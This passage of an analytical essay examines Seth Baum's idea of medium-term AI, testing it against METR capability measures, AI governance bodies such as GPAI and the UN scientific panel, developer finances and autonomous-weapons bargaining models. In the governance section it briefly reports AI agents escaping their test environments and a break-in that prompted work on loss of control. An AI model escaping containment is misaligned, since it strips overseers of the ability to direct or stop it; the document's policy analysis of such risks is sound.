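| Impact | Near | Near | Near as Baum counts it, long if lasting effects count | Long |
| Urgency | Near | Long | Near | Near |

Only the sentencing software falls in the same category on every scale. The bomber moves from near-term to long-term when measured in years, and its software is not urgent because a later crew can replace it. Lasting inequality is near-term if judged by its cause and long-term if judged by its effect, but never medium-term. AGI within ten years can be near-term, medium-term or long-term, depending on the scale. In 2020 it had no clear path, but if it arrived by 2030 the missing breakthrough cannot have been very hard to find, so "medium" seems fair for feasibility. It is also urgent, because there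 would be little time to prepare, which reverses the order that Baum supposed. AGI is the only one of the four cases that is medium-term on any scale, yet Baum's definition counts it as long-term however soon it arrives.

The term seems to fit an ordinary case better than these hard ones. In 2020, the city-wide traffic system that the Edmonton group imagined could plausibly have been about ten years off. It would be harder to build than a navigation app, larger in its effects and far short of general intelligence, so it would be medium-term on most of the scales. Feasibility tends to go with certainty, and capability with impact, so "medium-term" works well enough as a label for many problems.

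The term "medium" is less useful for claiming that there is one middle period, because the scales of years, feasibility, capability and impact diverge most on the problems that divided the two camps. Someone worried about biased algorithms might care about the years from 2025 to 2035 because that is when the algorithms' effects become hard to undo, while someone worried about AGI might care about them because that is the time left for making it safe. Both could say that the medium term is important and mean the same decade, yet want different work done in it.

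### The systems of late 2026

Baum defined his terms from the standpoint of 2019–2020 and expected their contents to shift. But if the standpoint moves with the reader, medium-term AI can never arrive, because AI becomes near-term as soon as somebody builds it. Testing the category in late 2026 therefore requires keeping the standpoint at 2020. Measured in years from then, the medium term runs from 2025 to 2030 if it means five to ten years away, or from 2025 to 2035 if it means five to fifteen, so it has begun under either definition.

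The most widely used measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they typically take people. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the longest horizon on METR's software tasks at about five hours in January 2026 and about 12 by early March. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

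The scale is uneven, so a model halfway along it is not necessarily halfway to the capability at its far end. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

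A long time horizon also does not amount to general intelligence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. In some fields these systems can do work that takes a skilled person a day or more, while in others they fall short of people. Baum's test for long-term AI is at least human-level general intelligence, so these systems are still medium-term.

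Feasibility is harder to judge, because it depends on what counted as a clear path in 2020. Baum, who is not a computer scientist, left his paper's section on medium-term techniques as a placeholder for others to fill. "Medium" is again the better label for the systems of 2026, though not by much. The case for calling them near-term AI that took a while is that progress was steady and looks like the straightforward extension of existing methods. By Cotra's account, the horizon for software took slightly more than six months to double between 2019 and 2025. But METR did not publish that trend until 2025, so the path was clear only in hindsight.

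Baum's scale and Prunkl and Whittlestone's now give opposite results on certainty. Nobody doubts that people can build these systems, but it is difficult to say what the systems can do. The March 2026 estimate of about 12 hours had a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, gave 24 hours as her median forecast for the end of the year. Less than two months later, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

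This is a problem for the sweet spot, which depends on using current trends to predict at least five years ahead. If the time horizon doubled every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, it would grow about 33,000-fold in five years, from 12 hours to roughly 200 years of full-time work. At the slower pace that Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, it would reach about six years at most, and a range that wide is of little use to a planner.

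The largest impact that METR has tried to measure is on AI research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Largely because of this, all six forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows things down much. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Such a system would not necessarily be AGI, because it might still be worse than people at other kinds of work, and the forecast relies on an estimate with a wide range. Even so, it puts something very close to Baum's long term about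 a year away. The forecasters published quickly, at the risk of some errors, because they considered the topic urgent, although Baum's urgency scale would have ranked it last.

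## The argument that both camps should care about the middle period

Baum defined medium-term AI to find something that presentists and futurists might both want to work on. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, he stated this hope as a claim that could be false, which he called the medium-term AI hypothesis. The hypothesis is that at some stage between the near and the long term, AI and the social issues it raises are important from each camp's own perspective.

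The claim is fairly modest because it requires only one such period, which need not fill the whole gap between near-term and long-term AI. Both camps must find the same years important, but they may have different reasons, and neither has to rank those years above its usual concerns. Two people could therefore accept the hypothesis and still disagree about how to spend the same research budget.

### Whether people would agree, and whether they should

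The hypothesis has an empirical form and a normative one. The empirical form is that presentists and futurists already think the medium term is important, or would tend to think so if they had the chance to reflect. Baum doubted that many already did, since hardly anyone had paid the period any attention. The normative form is that their values commit them to treating the medium term as important, whether or not they have noticed.

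Baum says the empirical form matters more, because peace between the camps depends on what actual people would accept. Testing it would have meant consulting those people, which he left to later work. In his paper he argues mainly for the normative form. He treats each "perspective" as if it could rate things as important without anyone holding it, which he admits he does for convenience.

The empirical form does not follow easily from the normative one. A futurist may accept that the medium term will shape AGI and still think that a year spent directly on AGI safety does more good. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the prominent disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and only secondarily about the machines. Their main example is the dispute over whether AGI would transform society. If they are right,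 two people with identical values could still disagree about the medium term. Someone who thinks that new technology always spreads slowly through existing institutions will expect the medium term to resemble the present, while someone who expects a sharp break will see it as the last chance to prepare.

### What has to be true

The hypothesis holds only if presentist interest fades slowly enough, futurist interest begins early enough, and some of today's techniques or social problems last long enough to connect the two.

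Baum argues that presentfocused interest would extend beyond the near term for two reasons. First, the path to building an AI system becomes unclear gradually, so interest should also decline gradually. Second, many presentists' concerns, such as social justice, armed conflict and transport, will persist into the medium term, and people can think about them more coherently than about life with AGI.

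How slowly the interest fades depends on the presentist's reasons. Ng argued that nobody could work productively on distant AI, so his interest should fade as fast as foresight does, and he claimed very little foresight beyond a few years. Crawford was concerned about who gets hurt, and that concern doesn't weaken with time. Someone who objected to biased sentencing software in 2016 has the same reason to object to it in 2036, provided that people can do something useful about 2036 now. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for presentists who argue from justice than for those who argue from engineering.

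Futurists have a different reason to care. Somebody will design and build the first AGI during the medium term, so what happens then will influence the long term. That influence is their only reason as futurists to care, so a medium-term disaster that made no difference to AGI would not concern them. Baum expects them to care most about the years just before AGI, and about earlier years only insofar as they affect AGI.

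An earlier sign of interest came three weeks after Baum's paper, when Kokotajlo (2020) complained in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* that people who reason about AGI usually imagine it arriving in a world much like the present one, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by then. He began a list of possible changes, which he called a "fun speculative brainstorm". This hardly amounts to a research programme, but it gives futurists a reason to study the middle period even if AGI is not close, because they need to know what sort of world it will arrive in.

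Baum thinks the two interests could be connected through the technology or through its social setting. The technology would connect them if AI that resembles today's also influences AGI, because both camps would then have reason to study the same systems. Some safety research already worked like this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, dealt with near-term AI, but Amodei described it as relevant to long-term AI too.

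The social route works if medium-term AI raises the same issues as near-term AI and the society of that period also influences AGI. Baum gives the example of autonomous weapons. People already debate whether these weapons can tell soldiers from civilians, and may still do so as the technology improves. The same weapons could also contribute to an arms race for AGI. The social route requires two links where the technological route requires one, but it could still hold if AI techniques changed completely. Even if AGI came from a method nobody had thought of in 2020, the same governments and companies might still develop it.

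The evidence on techniques is mixed. A 2025 Tech Policy Press essay against treating AGI as imminent cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, AGI may not look much like current systems, which weakens the technological route. But the survey came before the advances of 2026, and a system that needs one new technique could still use most of the current ones. Baum imagines AI missing just one breakthrough for many decades, with the issues staying much the same until someone makes it.

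Baum thinks a long medium term would more often mean less continuity, and with it a dead zone, a period too opaque to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. If AGI were 500 years away, presentists would be unlikely to care about most of the years before it. But he holds that medium-term AI can matter for its own sake, to the people alive then, so serious harm could occur in years that neither camp had thought worth preparing for.

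### A worked example with invented numbers

Baum illustrates this with two sketches, each showing presentist interest falling over time and futurist interest rising. The curves overlap in one sketch and leave a dead zone between them in the other. Both curves are roughly exponential, though he says there is "no particular basis" for that shape. The numbers below have no firmer basis and only illustrate how the argument works.

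Let AGI arrive in *T* years and let the near term end after *N* years. Presentist interest starts at 1 and halves every four years. Futurist interest is 1 when AGI arrives and halves with every eight years before that. Suppose a camp finds a year important if its interest in that year is at least a quarter. Presentists then find the first *P* = 8 years important, and futurists the last *F* = 16 years before AGI.

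The shared period begins once the near term is over and futurists have begun to care. It ends when presentists lose interest or AGI arrives, whichever happens sooner. The hypothesis therefore holds when

max(*N*, *T* − *F*) < min(*P*, *T*).

With *N* = 3, the result depends on when AGI arrives:

| AGI arrives in | Presentists care about | Futurists care about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | Years 0 to 8 | Years 24 to 40 | Dead zone from year 8 to year 24 |
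| 22 years | Years 0 to 8 | Years 6 to 22 | Overlap from year 6 to year 8 |
| 15 years | Years 0 to 8 | Years 0 to 15 | Overlap from year 3 to year 8 |
| 5 years | Years 0 to 5 | Years 0 to 5 | Overlap from year 3 to year 5 |
| 2 years | Years 0 to 2 | Years 0 to 2 | No middle period left |

As AGI gets closer, the dead zone shrinks, and it disappears when *T* falls to 24, the sum of *P* and *F*. The overlap then grows to five years and stays at that length until AGI is eight years away. After that it shrinks, and it is gone when AGI is three years away, because AGI then arrives before the near term has ended.

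The result for 40 years depends on the threshold for "important", which Baum does not set. If a sixteenth is enough instead of a quarter, *P* rises to 16 and *F* to 32. Both camps then consider years 8 to 16 important, which had been part of the dead zone. With a low enough threshold, the hypothesis is true of almost any future that has a medium term.

Futurists are also uncertain about *T*, and this can create an overlap where there would otherwise be a dead zone. Suppose they think AGI is equally likely to arrive in 15 years or in 40. Averaged over the two cases, their interest reaches a quarter shortly before year 6, so with the original threshold the overlap lasts about two years. It would last five years if they were sure of 15, and there would be no overlap if they were sure of 40.

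Fast progress may also shrink the overlap by lowering *P*. The example fixes *P* at 8, but forecasts about AI go out of date sooner when AI improves faster. If presentists could forecast only three years ahead, their interest would end with the near term, and the two camps would have no shared interest in the medium term, whenever AGI arrived.

The starting year also matters. If AGI arrives in 2028, someone looking ahead from 2020 with the original numbers would find that the camps share the years from 2023 to 2028, while someone starting from 2026 would find no middle period left. But people act on the date they expect, and the surveys available to Baum in 2020 mostly suggested that AGI was decades away. Anyone who then expected AGI in 2060 would have seen a dead zone from 2028 to 2044 and little reason to look for common ground. By the time shorter forecasts gave them a reason, most of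 the shared period might have passed.

### Institutions that were supposed to last

Baum looked for continuity in four areas. He found strong support for the hypothesis in governance institutions and ambiguous support in collective action. He left the question open for companies and found "substantial potential" in the military.

He argues that institutions matter because they change slowly. The United Nations Security Council has the same five permanent members as in 1945, although they arguably no longer match the distribution of power, because any change needs a consensus that nobody can reach. Argentina may object to adding Brazil, for example, and Pakistan may object to adding India. Governments were setting up their first AI bodies in 2020, so decisions made then could still bind people when AGI arrived.

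Baum's main example was the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which Canada and France had proposed and soon renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. GPAI's founding documents listed topics such as privacy, the future of work and human rights, but did not mention AGI. Baum thought that GPAI might last as long as the IPCC if it became established, and that it could take up long-term issues if people interested in them took part.

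The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) did not work as its founders had intended. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the United States stayed out at first and joined in 2020, partly to shape the body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The body's name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. GPAI began that year with 15 members, but centres in Paris and Montreal ran the substantive work, and other governments felt it belonged to the two founders. Those governments also found it nearly impossible to fund a centre that belonged to another state. Contributions were small or voluntary, and staff kept leaving. Many of the experts thought their role was to recommend policy, while several governments wanted practical tools and intended to keep policy for themselves.

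In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. GPAI had 29 members by then, and OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the combined partnership. OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) proposed keeping the GPAI brand and putting all members on an equal footing. The aims included lower costs and less duplication. The new partnership's council first met in Belgrade that December (OECD, *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*). GPAI's name and most of its purpose survived the merger, but it had lasted only four years as an independent body.

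Baum's other expectation proved more accurate. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* describes a meeting of the merged organisation's AI Futures group, which discussed subjects ranging from immediate technical risks to long-term effects on society. One of the group's two chairs was Stuart Russell, who had replied to Etzioni for the worried camp in 2016. By December 2026 the organisation's website carried OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article about what governments should do now that AI agents from several companies had escaped their test environments. The article gives the views of its three authors, not the organisation's, but loss of control over AI had clearly become an acceptable subject there.

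In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that is the nearest thing to the panel Canada and France first wanted. Its preliminary report covered seven areas, including the economy, human rights, democracy, child safety and the future course of AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its first shorter brief was about the Hugging Face break-in and defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The United Nations' announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Presentists and futurists could both find their concerns in the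 panel's work.

The two camps still disagreed after they had a shared agenda. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the preliminary report's definition of AI left out the people who design and train it. He thought the definition was political despite its neutral tone, and he feared that governments would copy the omission into policy. The September brief partly answered this objection by identifying neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the break-in, but it was more concerned that training might give agents goals of their own. Both sides were now arguing about the same report, which was some progress.

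Nobody can yet tell whether the panel will last. It first met in March 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that scientific bodies of this kind decline when they fail to balance independence against political support. How long the panel needs to last depends on when AGI arrives. If the medium term is only ten years long, the panel does not have to match the IPCC's record, but it also has less time to get established. According to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, it would double between seven and twelve times before a body that spent four years sorting out its budget and mission, as GPAI did, was ready. Baum was right that AI institutions could come to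 serve both camps, but his evidence for their durability came from institutions much older than any in AI, and GPAI's record gives little reason to expect the same of AI institutions.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

A collective action problem arises when each party gains by doing something that leaves the whole group worse off. AI developers face one if each can gain an advantage by cutting corners on safety. Baum took three kinds of remedy from social science: government regulation, private ownership and self-organisation by the community concerned.

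He expected little from governments acting globally. A world authority that could monitor AI projects and stop dangerous ones by force might solve the problem in theory, but states would not give up the sovereignty, and such an authority could turn totalitarian. Even a modest treaty would be difficult, because people can develop AI anywhere and countries differ so much in what they can do.

Private ownership works for some natural resources, since an owner who wants a fishery to last can charge for access. Access to software is too hard to control, but advanced chips come from a few large, visible factories, whose owners could in principle demand restraint from their customers. They have little reason to, because most of the benefit would go to other people. The remaining option was self-organisation, which often works in practice. The Partnership on AI, whose members include developers and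 groups such as Amnesty International, had admitted the Chinese company Baidu in 2018, and many AGI projects shared staff or worked together. These efforts were too new for Baum to judge.

Later events mostly support his doubts. Developers of advanced AI can now report on how they manage risks under a voluntary scheme, and OECD's *Inside AI risk management* began to analyse reports under the scheme's second version in November 2026. But a company can report on its risks without slowing down. Little seems to have followed Baum's hopeful sign on China, judging by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

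The clearest case is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and says it would hold back if others did. It published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. On his reading, AI that helps to build better AI is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it, which any other developer could say about its own rivals.

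This supports the hypothesis better than Baum suggests. He called the support ambiguous because he could not tell whether any of the remedies would work. But the hypothesis is about whether an issue matters to both camps, and an unsolved problem can matter at least as much as a solved one. For example, developers who skip tests to win a race endanger both today's customers and the future that futurists worry about.

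### Whether work towards AGI pays for itself

Baum left the verdict on companies open because he could not say whether near-term products would be profitable steps towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) had introduced the term "AGI profit–R&D synergy" for any situation in which research towards AGI brings short-term profits. If near-term products created this synergy, the technology itself would connect the camps. The synergy would also make AGI harder to govern, because companies would have an immediate financial reason to keep developing it.

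Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found that most corporate AGI projects did not state profit as a goal, though many presumably sought it, so it was hard to tell what the companies wanted. By late 2026 two of the leading developers had revenues large enough to examine Baum's question, provided that one distinguishes sales that help pay for research from sales that cover all costs.

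In 2025, revenue covered only part of what Anthropic and OpenAI spent, and investors covered the rest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion and spent $4.1 billion on training models. Running the models for customers cost roughly another $2.7 billion, which left $1.8 billion, less than half of what training cost. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year on revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

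Anthropic's finances then changed quickly. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year before, and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. For each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, the company earned less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, while Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion.

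The adjusted measure leaves out some real costs, such as paying staff in shares. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15 per cent in the third quarter, but an operating loss of $567 million by the ordinary measure. Its much larger loss of $80 billion in the first half came mostly from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which used no cash. The business brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in those six months.

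OpenAI still depended on investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so sales covered a little under half of its spending. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so their revenues are hard to compare directly, but neither method would turn OpenAI's loss into a profit.

Most of Baum's question can therefore be answered from the companies' finances. Sales of current models pay for a large part of the work on more capable ones at OpenAI, and roughly cover it at Anthropic. The research and the product are also hard to separate, because the model that a company trains as a step towards more general AI is the one it sells next. Sales also help to attract investment, and Epoch AI credits the rapid growth of sales and investment with letting the two companies expand their computing power faster than the world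 as a whole. The finances don't show whether this line of research leads to AGI, which may need a wholly different method.

Coding agents create a further link that Baum's term does not quite cover. OpenAI researchers' spending on them was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Companies also sell these agents to ordinary programmers, so the same technology that brings in revenue speeds up AI research. Someone worried about programmers' jobs and someone worried about AI that improves itself therefore have reason to study the same tool. This technological route to overlap is now the best evidence for the hypothesis.

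Baum's fear about incentives also looks reasonable. He pointed to tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which had tried to avoid regulation by spreading doubt about the harm they did, and thought AI companies might do the same. Mowshowitz makes a milder accusation against Anthropic, that its prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it looks like a normal business.

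Anthropic has tried to protect itself against such pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must by law balance its shareholders' interests against the public benefit, and that a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Even a perfectly governed company would have competitors. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* presents a model idealised in favour of well-meaning funders, in which safe AGI products are possible and the funders are willing to give up profit to make them. They still cannot minimise harm, because other firms can release unrestricted products and the funders can only compete with those products for users.

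Anthropic has also signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, by Tully's count, and cannot cancel 70 per cent of that, or about $441 billion. It must pay for this capacity even if it doesn't use it, so slowing down would now cost it far more than lost sales.

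## Military AI and instability between states

Armed forces were the fourth area in which Baum looked for continuity, and the one most likely to give both camps a shared concern. Presentists already worried about killer robots, and some futurists worried that great powers would race each other to AGI. Armed forces also plan decades ahead, so they routinely consider the medium term. Parson and colleagues listed autonomous weapons among the few immediate concerns that would grow as their use spread.

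### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces had such weapons long before the debate about medium-term AI. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Many follow fixed rules, like the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, also lists the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and Harpy-class munitions, which circle until they find a target. South Korea has a robot sentry for its border with the North that can demand a spoken password and shoot anyone who answers incorrectly.

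By Baum's definition, all of these are near-term AI, since they exist. They need little intelligence because their surroundings are simple. Anything that flies fast towards a warship in battle is probably hostile, and hardly anyone has an innocent reason to walk across the Korean border. In a town where fighters and civilians mix, the weapon has to tell them apart, as the laws of war require of any attacker. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* bases its argument on this task. Baum thought that near-term AI could not distinguish acceptable from unacceptable targets well enough, but that medium-term AI might. Presentists who worried about autonomous weapons therefore had a reason to look beyond the near term.

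How accurate a weapon must be depends on how many civilians are nearby. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people, ten of them combatants, and its software classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It will target about ten combatants and ten civilians, so about half of its targets will be civilians. To reduce the civilian share to one target in a hundred, the software could misclassify only about one civilian in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a weapon that does very well in a test could still be unlawful in a city.

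AI may also help. Harvard's Belfer Center finds it plausible that AI will lead militaries to misidentify targets less often. It describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. It adds that the legal limits on autonomous weapons are still unfinished.

Baum's argument works best for people who object to mistakes. If the software became accurate enough, their objection would weaken and their interest in the subject might fade. People who think that no machine should decide to kill a person would still object throughout the medium term, however accurate the software became. Rosert and Sauer, whom Baum cites in this passage, urged opponents in the title of their 2019 article to "put human dignity first". An objection based on dignity is therefore a firmer basis for presentist interest than the one Baum gives.

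Baum suggested that the same weapons are relevant to futurists because they could contribute to arms races for long-term AI. He warned that "arms race" often means only a competition to build AGI first, without armaments, though some writers expect a military race. He did not explain how autonomous weapons would lead to such a race. Presumably a state that feared a rival's weapons would spend more on AI of every kind, and some of that research would apply to long-term AI.

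A source that Baum recommends casts doubt on this. The US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, what AGI might mean for the department. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) lists several military systems with some autonomy, including the Korean sentry, an unmanned strike aircraft and an unmanned ship for tracking submarines. It describes them as "not even a small step" towards the kind of autonomy that matters for AGI, the ability to set one's own goals. They only follow rules, however complicated, that people have given them.

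If JASON was right, autonomous weapons could connect the camps only through rivalry between states, because the technology itself did not lead toward AGI. Baum had found a few AGI projects with military connections. Most were American university groups with grants from military research agencies, and one was a small team at Singapore's defence research organisation. None looked like a major strategic programme, so in 2020 the futurist half of his case was a possibility with little evidence yet to support it.

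### When armed forces are careful

Many people in AI distrusted the military. Google employees, for example, had protested against Project Maven, their company's work for the Pentagon. Baum thought the critics were overlooking that armed forces dislike weapons that do unexpected things, and so can be useful advocates for safety.

Baum's evidence was JASON's discussion of the "ilities": reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability and several more. JASON judged deep learning weak on them because a deep network fits a function in a space of perhaps millions of dimensions, with shapes so intricate that people have little intuition for how the network will fail. Engineering disciplines tend to begin as a craft, become commercial while still relying on trial and error, and only later become a profession whose members can vouch for their products. JASON placed deep learning early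 in the commercial stage. In a passage Baum quotes, it called these weaknesses "a potential roadblock" to the Pentagon's use of such systems, especially lethal ones.

ARI made much the same complaint nine years later. It treats brittleness and opacity as design faults that operators cannot correct, because the conditions for oversight are largely set once a weapon is in service. It wants developers to obtain certification before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a weapon is likely to fail. Reliability was a current issue in 2017 and remained one in 2026, which supports Baum on one point.

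Baum did not think armed forces would always be careful. He retells an interview from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, in which Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research compared autonomous weapons with submarines. The United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare (attacks on merchant ships without warning) in the 1920s and 1930s, but reversed its position immediately after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons, Schuette replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?"

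Baum concluded that cautious development is much more likely in peacetime. Any state that rushes a technology to gain an advantage has less time to look for unintended consequences, and war makes the advantage seem more urgent. But one remark about one weapon is weak evidence for a general rule. In the same war, the armies fighting in Europe did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield, partly because each side feared that the other would reply in kind. A limit may therefore survive a war if breaking it brings prompt retaliation. It is hard to see how retaliation would enforce a limit on autonomous weapons, because an enemy may not be able to detect their use. A drone looks the same whether or not somebody is steering it.

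### Cheap weapons and credible threats

*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019), a paper from the UCLA workshop, examines how such weapons affect relations between states before any fighting starts. Sterbenz and Trager took existing models of crisis bargaining, chiefly those of the political scientist James Fearon, and looked at what happens in them when one side would lose less by going to war.

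The players are a challenger, which wants a disputed good such as territory, and a target, which holds it. The challenger moves first by making a threat, which it may back with a costly signal. The target then concedes or resists. If it resists, the challenger must fight or back down. Only the challenger knows how much it values the good and how much war would harm it, and every challenger wants to seem willing to fight, so the target has good reason to doubt the threat.

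Let *p* be the probability that the challenger wins a war, *v* the value it puts on the good and *c* its cost of fighting. It is resolved, meaning that it would really fight, when

*pv* − *c* > 0.

The target makes the same calculation with its own value and cost, and with 1 − *p* as its chance of winning.

A threat is believable when making it involves a loss or risk that a bluffer would not accept. Some signals cost money immediately, such as moving an army to the border. Others hurt the challenger only if it backs down, such as a public promise that voters would punish a president for breaking. A tripwire force is a small body of troops, too weak to win, stationed where an enemy attack would kill many of them and so bring their country into the war. It combines both kinds of signal, because it costs money to deploy and makes backing down harmful.

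In a simplified version, the challengers most tempted to bluff value the good at just under *c*/*p*, almost enough to fight for it. If the target gives in to any threat it believes, a signal deters these bluffers only if it costs about *c*/*p* or more. With *p* = 0.8 and a war that costs the challenger 12 units, the signal must cost about 15. If autonomous weapons cut the cost of war to 4, a signal that costs about 5 is enough.

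Sterbenz and Trager find that when a strong state with autonomous weapons threatens a weak one that cannot hit back, it needs to sacrifice little to be believed, because everyone can see how little it would lose in a war. Lower losses also make states willing to fight over things they would once have let go. With the same numbers, a challenger that values the good at 10 would not have fought when its losses were 12, because 0.8 × 10 is only 8, but it will fight now that they are lower. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong states to make more threats over lesser matters.

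The strong state also loses some ways of showing that it is serious. Moving drones to a border is so cheap that it shows less resolve than moving an army, and risking soldiers' lives in a tripwire force would look disproportionate. Quiet diplomacy works partly because making a demand is risky, and a very powerful state risks little. The state is left to rely on its reputation for carrying out threats. This gives it a reason to fight over something minor to protect its record, and the target has the same reason not to give way. Sterbenz and Trager think this will sometimes make war more likely.

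They expect much less change between states of equal power. Sending drones may cost almost nothing, but war with a nuclear power would still destroy a state's cities. If the cost of war in the example were 800 units, the signal would have to cost about 1,000, far more than any deployment of cheap machines. Such states would continue to risk soldiers' lives to show resolve, and doing so would be a stronger signal as it became rarer.

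Their evidence is more about reducing the attacker's casualties than about autonomy. They point out that the United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, but lost a tenth of its aerial personnel in Vietnam. People flew those drones remotely and decided when to fire. The effect on threats would be about the same if no weapon ever chose its own target, so much of the argument is near-term by Baum's definition. They also assume that only the challenger has the weapons, which becomes less realistic as drones get cheaper.

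Autonomy matters in the paper's separate discussion of speed. If machines react faster than people, a disabling first strike could become more attractive, and opposing systems might set each other off, as trading programs did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Scharre asks in an interview with 80,000 Hours whether a "flash war" could similarly escalate too fast for people to control. Sterbenz and Trager allow that autonomous systems could instead make escalation less likely, because a machine does not panic, and they leave the question to later research.

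Sterbenz and Trager's main idea has since spread. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) also argues that replacing soldiers makes it politically easier to start a war, and adds that this danger is closer than superintelligence and depends on fewer assumptions about technology. Senior security officials and experts interviewed for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) gave the same warning, and some spoke of "riskless warfare". Expert agreement is not enough to confirm the claim, which still needs the research Sterbenz and Trager asked for on whether states with these weapons really do make more threats.

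### Three kinds of stability, and one nuclear study

Strategic stability exists when rival states have little incentive to provoke each other. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), the fullest study of AI and nuclear war from this period, distinguishes three kinds. First-strike stability means no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability means a confrontation already under way, like the one over Cuba in 1962, is unlikely to escalate. Arms race stability means neither side has a military advantage the other must hurry to match.

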